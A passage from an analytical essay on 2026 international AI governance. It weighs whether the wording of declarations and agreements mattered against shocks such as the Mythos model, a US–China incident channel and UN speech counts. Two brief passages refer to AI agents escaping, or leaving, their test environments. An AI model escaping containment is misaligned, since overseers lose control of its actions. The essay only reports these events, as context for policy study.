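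Mythos seems to have changed that. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that shared alarm over the model led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue said the team's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks". At the May summit the two presidents agreed to begin talks. The September agreement came ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but about four months after that decision to talk.

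Some of the content had been proposed even before the July incident. The newsletter aisafetychina had summarised the views of a Chinese scholar who called a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States unrealistic. She recommended narrower subjects, including exchanges on safety evaluation, a dialogue on terminology, and "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". The governments chose the last of these and described it in almost the same words.

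Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. At meetings in New York before the summit, economic officials discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected little more than agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

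The United States and China did not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would now say "super intelligence" and promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI-related incidents" and does not contain the term "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' official English texts, and their sentences about the channel match almost word for word apart from the name of the technology. Two governments can evidently accept the same commitment under different names if they both want it. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that shared vocabulary has to come first.

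The commitment has little detail. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. On 11 November, nearly seven weeks after the announcement, Bessent still spoke of the channel as something he hoped to build with China at a meeting in Shenzhen, along with an exchange on standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). The channel did not yet meet the definition of a mandate used so far, since it had no known staff, money or duty to report.

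### What leaders said at the UN

Speeches at the UN give a second series of dates. Every September, heads of delegations speak in the General Assembly's general debate on whatever they choose. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports the Assembly president's count that five delegations raised AI in 2022 and 128 of the 194 that spoke did in 2026, more than raised climate change or human rights. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) reports that 39 speeches mentioned AI in 2023.

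The clearest result in this history is the first jump in the number of delegations raising AI. By September 2022 the OECD principles were three years old, the G20 had endorsed its version of them, and UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation. If international texts lead governments to raise a subject, these could have done so by then, but only five delegations raised AI that month. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. By the next September the number had risen nearly eightfold, before governments had published the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration or any General Assembly resolution on AI. Diplo's analysts attribute the rise mainly to ChatGPT, and the timing supports that explanation.

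The second rise, from 39 to 128, is much harder to interpret. Those three years contain several summits, the creation of the UN panel and the first Global Dialogue, as well as Mythos and the break-in. A foreign ministry that sent someone to Geneva in July 2026 probably had a paragraph on AI ready for September, whatever had happened at Hugging Face. Counts for 2024 and 2025, made by the same method, would show how much of the rise came before that summer. The speeches are public, so this would be a cheap thing to check. (The existing figures come from different counters. Diplo used an AI system to help analyse the speeches, and the UN's figure of 135 leaders for the same week in 2026 is slightly higher than the Assembly president's.)

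A mention of AI also doesn't show which risk the speaker had in mind. On the first day of the 2026 debate, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked a handful of technology companies for running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried that the benefits would be unequal and offered to host a global AI hub. Guterres asked for a framework for managing risks. Events may have led all three to mention AI, but what they said about it was much what one would have expected from them anyway.

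### Why the dates cannot settle it

There are too few cases to separate the four rival explanations. Each may or may not be at work in any given text, which makes 16 possible combinations, but there are only six main declarations from Bletchley to Paris, so several accounts will always fit.

The explanations also affect one another. Mythos alarmed officials, and their alarm changed American policy towards China. The events of 2026 may have led some executives to call for a slowdown, and governments then reacted to news of those calls. There may be no good answer to how much of the change came from events and how much from lobbying.

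Often the same people write the text and create the mandate, as British officials did in the months before Bletchley. Bessent negotiated the incident channel with China and also took part in Macron's November meeting. When the same officials do both, a single decision that outsiders never see can produce both the wording and the institution. Institutions are also often older than the words attached to them, as the British taskforce and the data protection authorities were.

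Some of the most important influence leaves no trace. If a drafter omits "safety" because she expects the United States to object, it has no reason to file an objection. A researcher who compares the final text with the delegations' comments would wrongly conclude that the United States had nothing to do with the omission.

### Where the wording still counted

Two effects of wording survive these objections fairly well. Neither is about getting a subject onto the agenda.

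Scope clauses have an effect of their own because they outlast the circumstances in which negotiators agreed on them. The UN's scientific panel could publish a brief on the OpenAI agents because a private company had been running them. Had the same agents escaped from a defence ministry's test, any government could have cited the "non-military" clause to object, however alarmed everyone was. Power explains how the clause got into the resolution, but the clause now limits the panel whether or not the states that wanted it still care, and removing it would take a new negotiation. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Guterres called for action on autonomous weapons, which his own panel is not allowed to study.

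The other effect comes from reused language. After a shock, governments want to announce something within weeks, so they reuse existing texts. The Government of the Netherlands' copy of the Paris declaration lists the work the declaration builds on: the Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments from Seoul, the G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. It omits Paris 2025, New Delhi and, more surprisingly, Bletchley. The signatories also kept the Seoul approach, in which each company sets its own limits on risk. They made the network that had dropped "safety" from its name the year before partly responsible for making evaluations comparable.

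New ideas did worse. By November, the international institution suggested in the Call for Control had been reduced to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The institution had no previously agreed language to support it, but it was also the most expensive and intrusive item on the list. Both reasons probably applied, so this case alone is weak evidence that wording mattered.

The word "incident", which blames nobody, was easier to agree on. It was in the Chinese scholar's proposal before July, the American–Chinese agreement in September and the Paris declaration in November, and Xinhua reports that Guterres asked in Bridgetown for openness about "serious incidents and near misses". Its definition now matters a great deal, because an agent that leaves its test environment without doing damage may or may not count as an incident. The Paris signatories have recognised the value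 of agreeing on a classification, and the officials who write it will decide which failures governments hear about.

A better study would look for wording that changed for reasons unrelated to the subject. The ILO's recommendation on platform work is an example, because delegates ran out of time to finish it. If governments apply the convention less fully on the points that the recommendation would have explained, the missing words are a plausible reason. Paragraphs lost this way are much better evidence of the effect of wording than paragraphs that a powerful state struck out, since the state's hostility could also explain why nothing happened afterwards.

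Researchers could do something similar with UN resolutions, for which successive drafts often exist. They would record which risks were in each draft and who asked for each change and why, then compare the budgets and tasks two years later for paragraphs that narrowly survived with those for paragraphs that were narrowly cut. They would have to interview negotiators before anyone knew the outcome, because people remember their reasons differently afterwards. They should decide in advance which events count as shocks. Including General Assembly resolutions on subjects other than AI would solve the problem of having too few cases.
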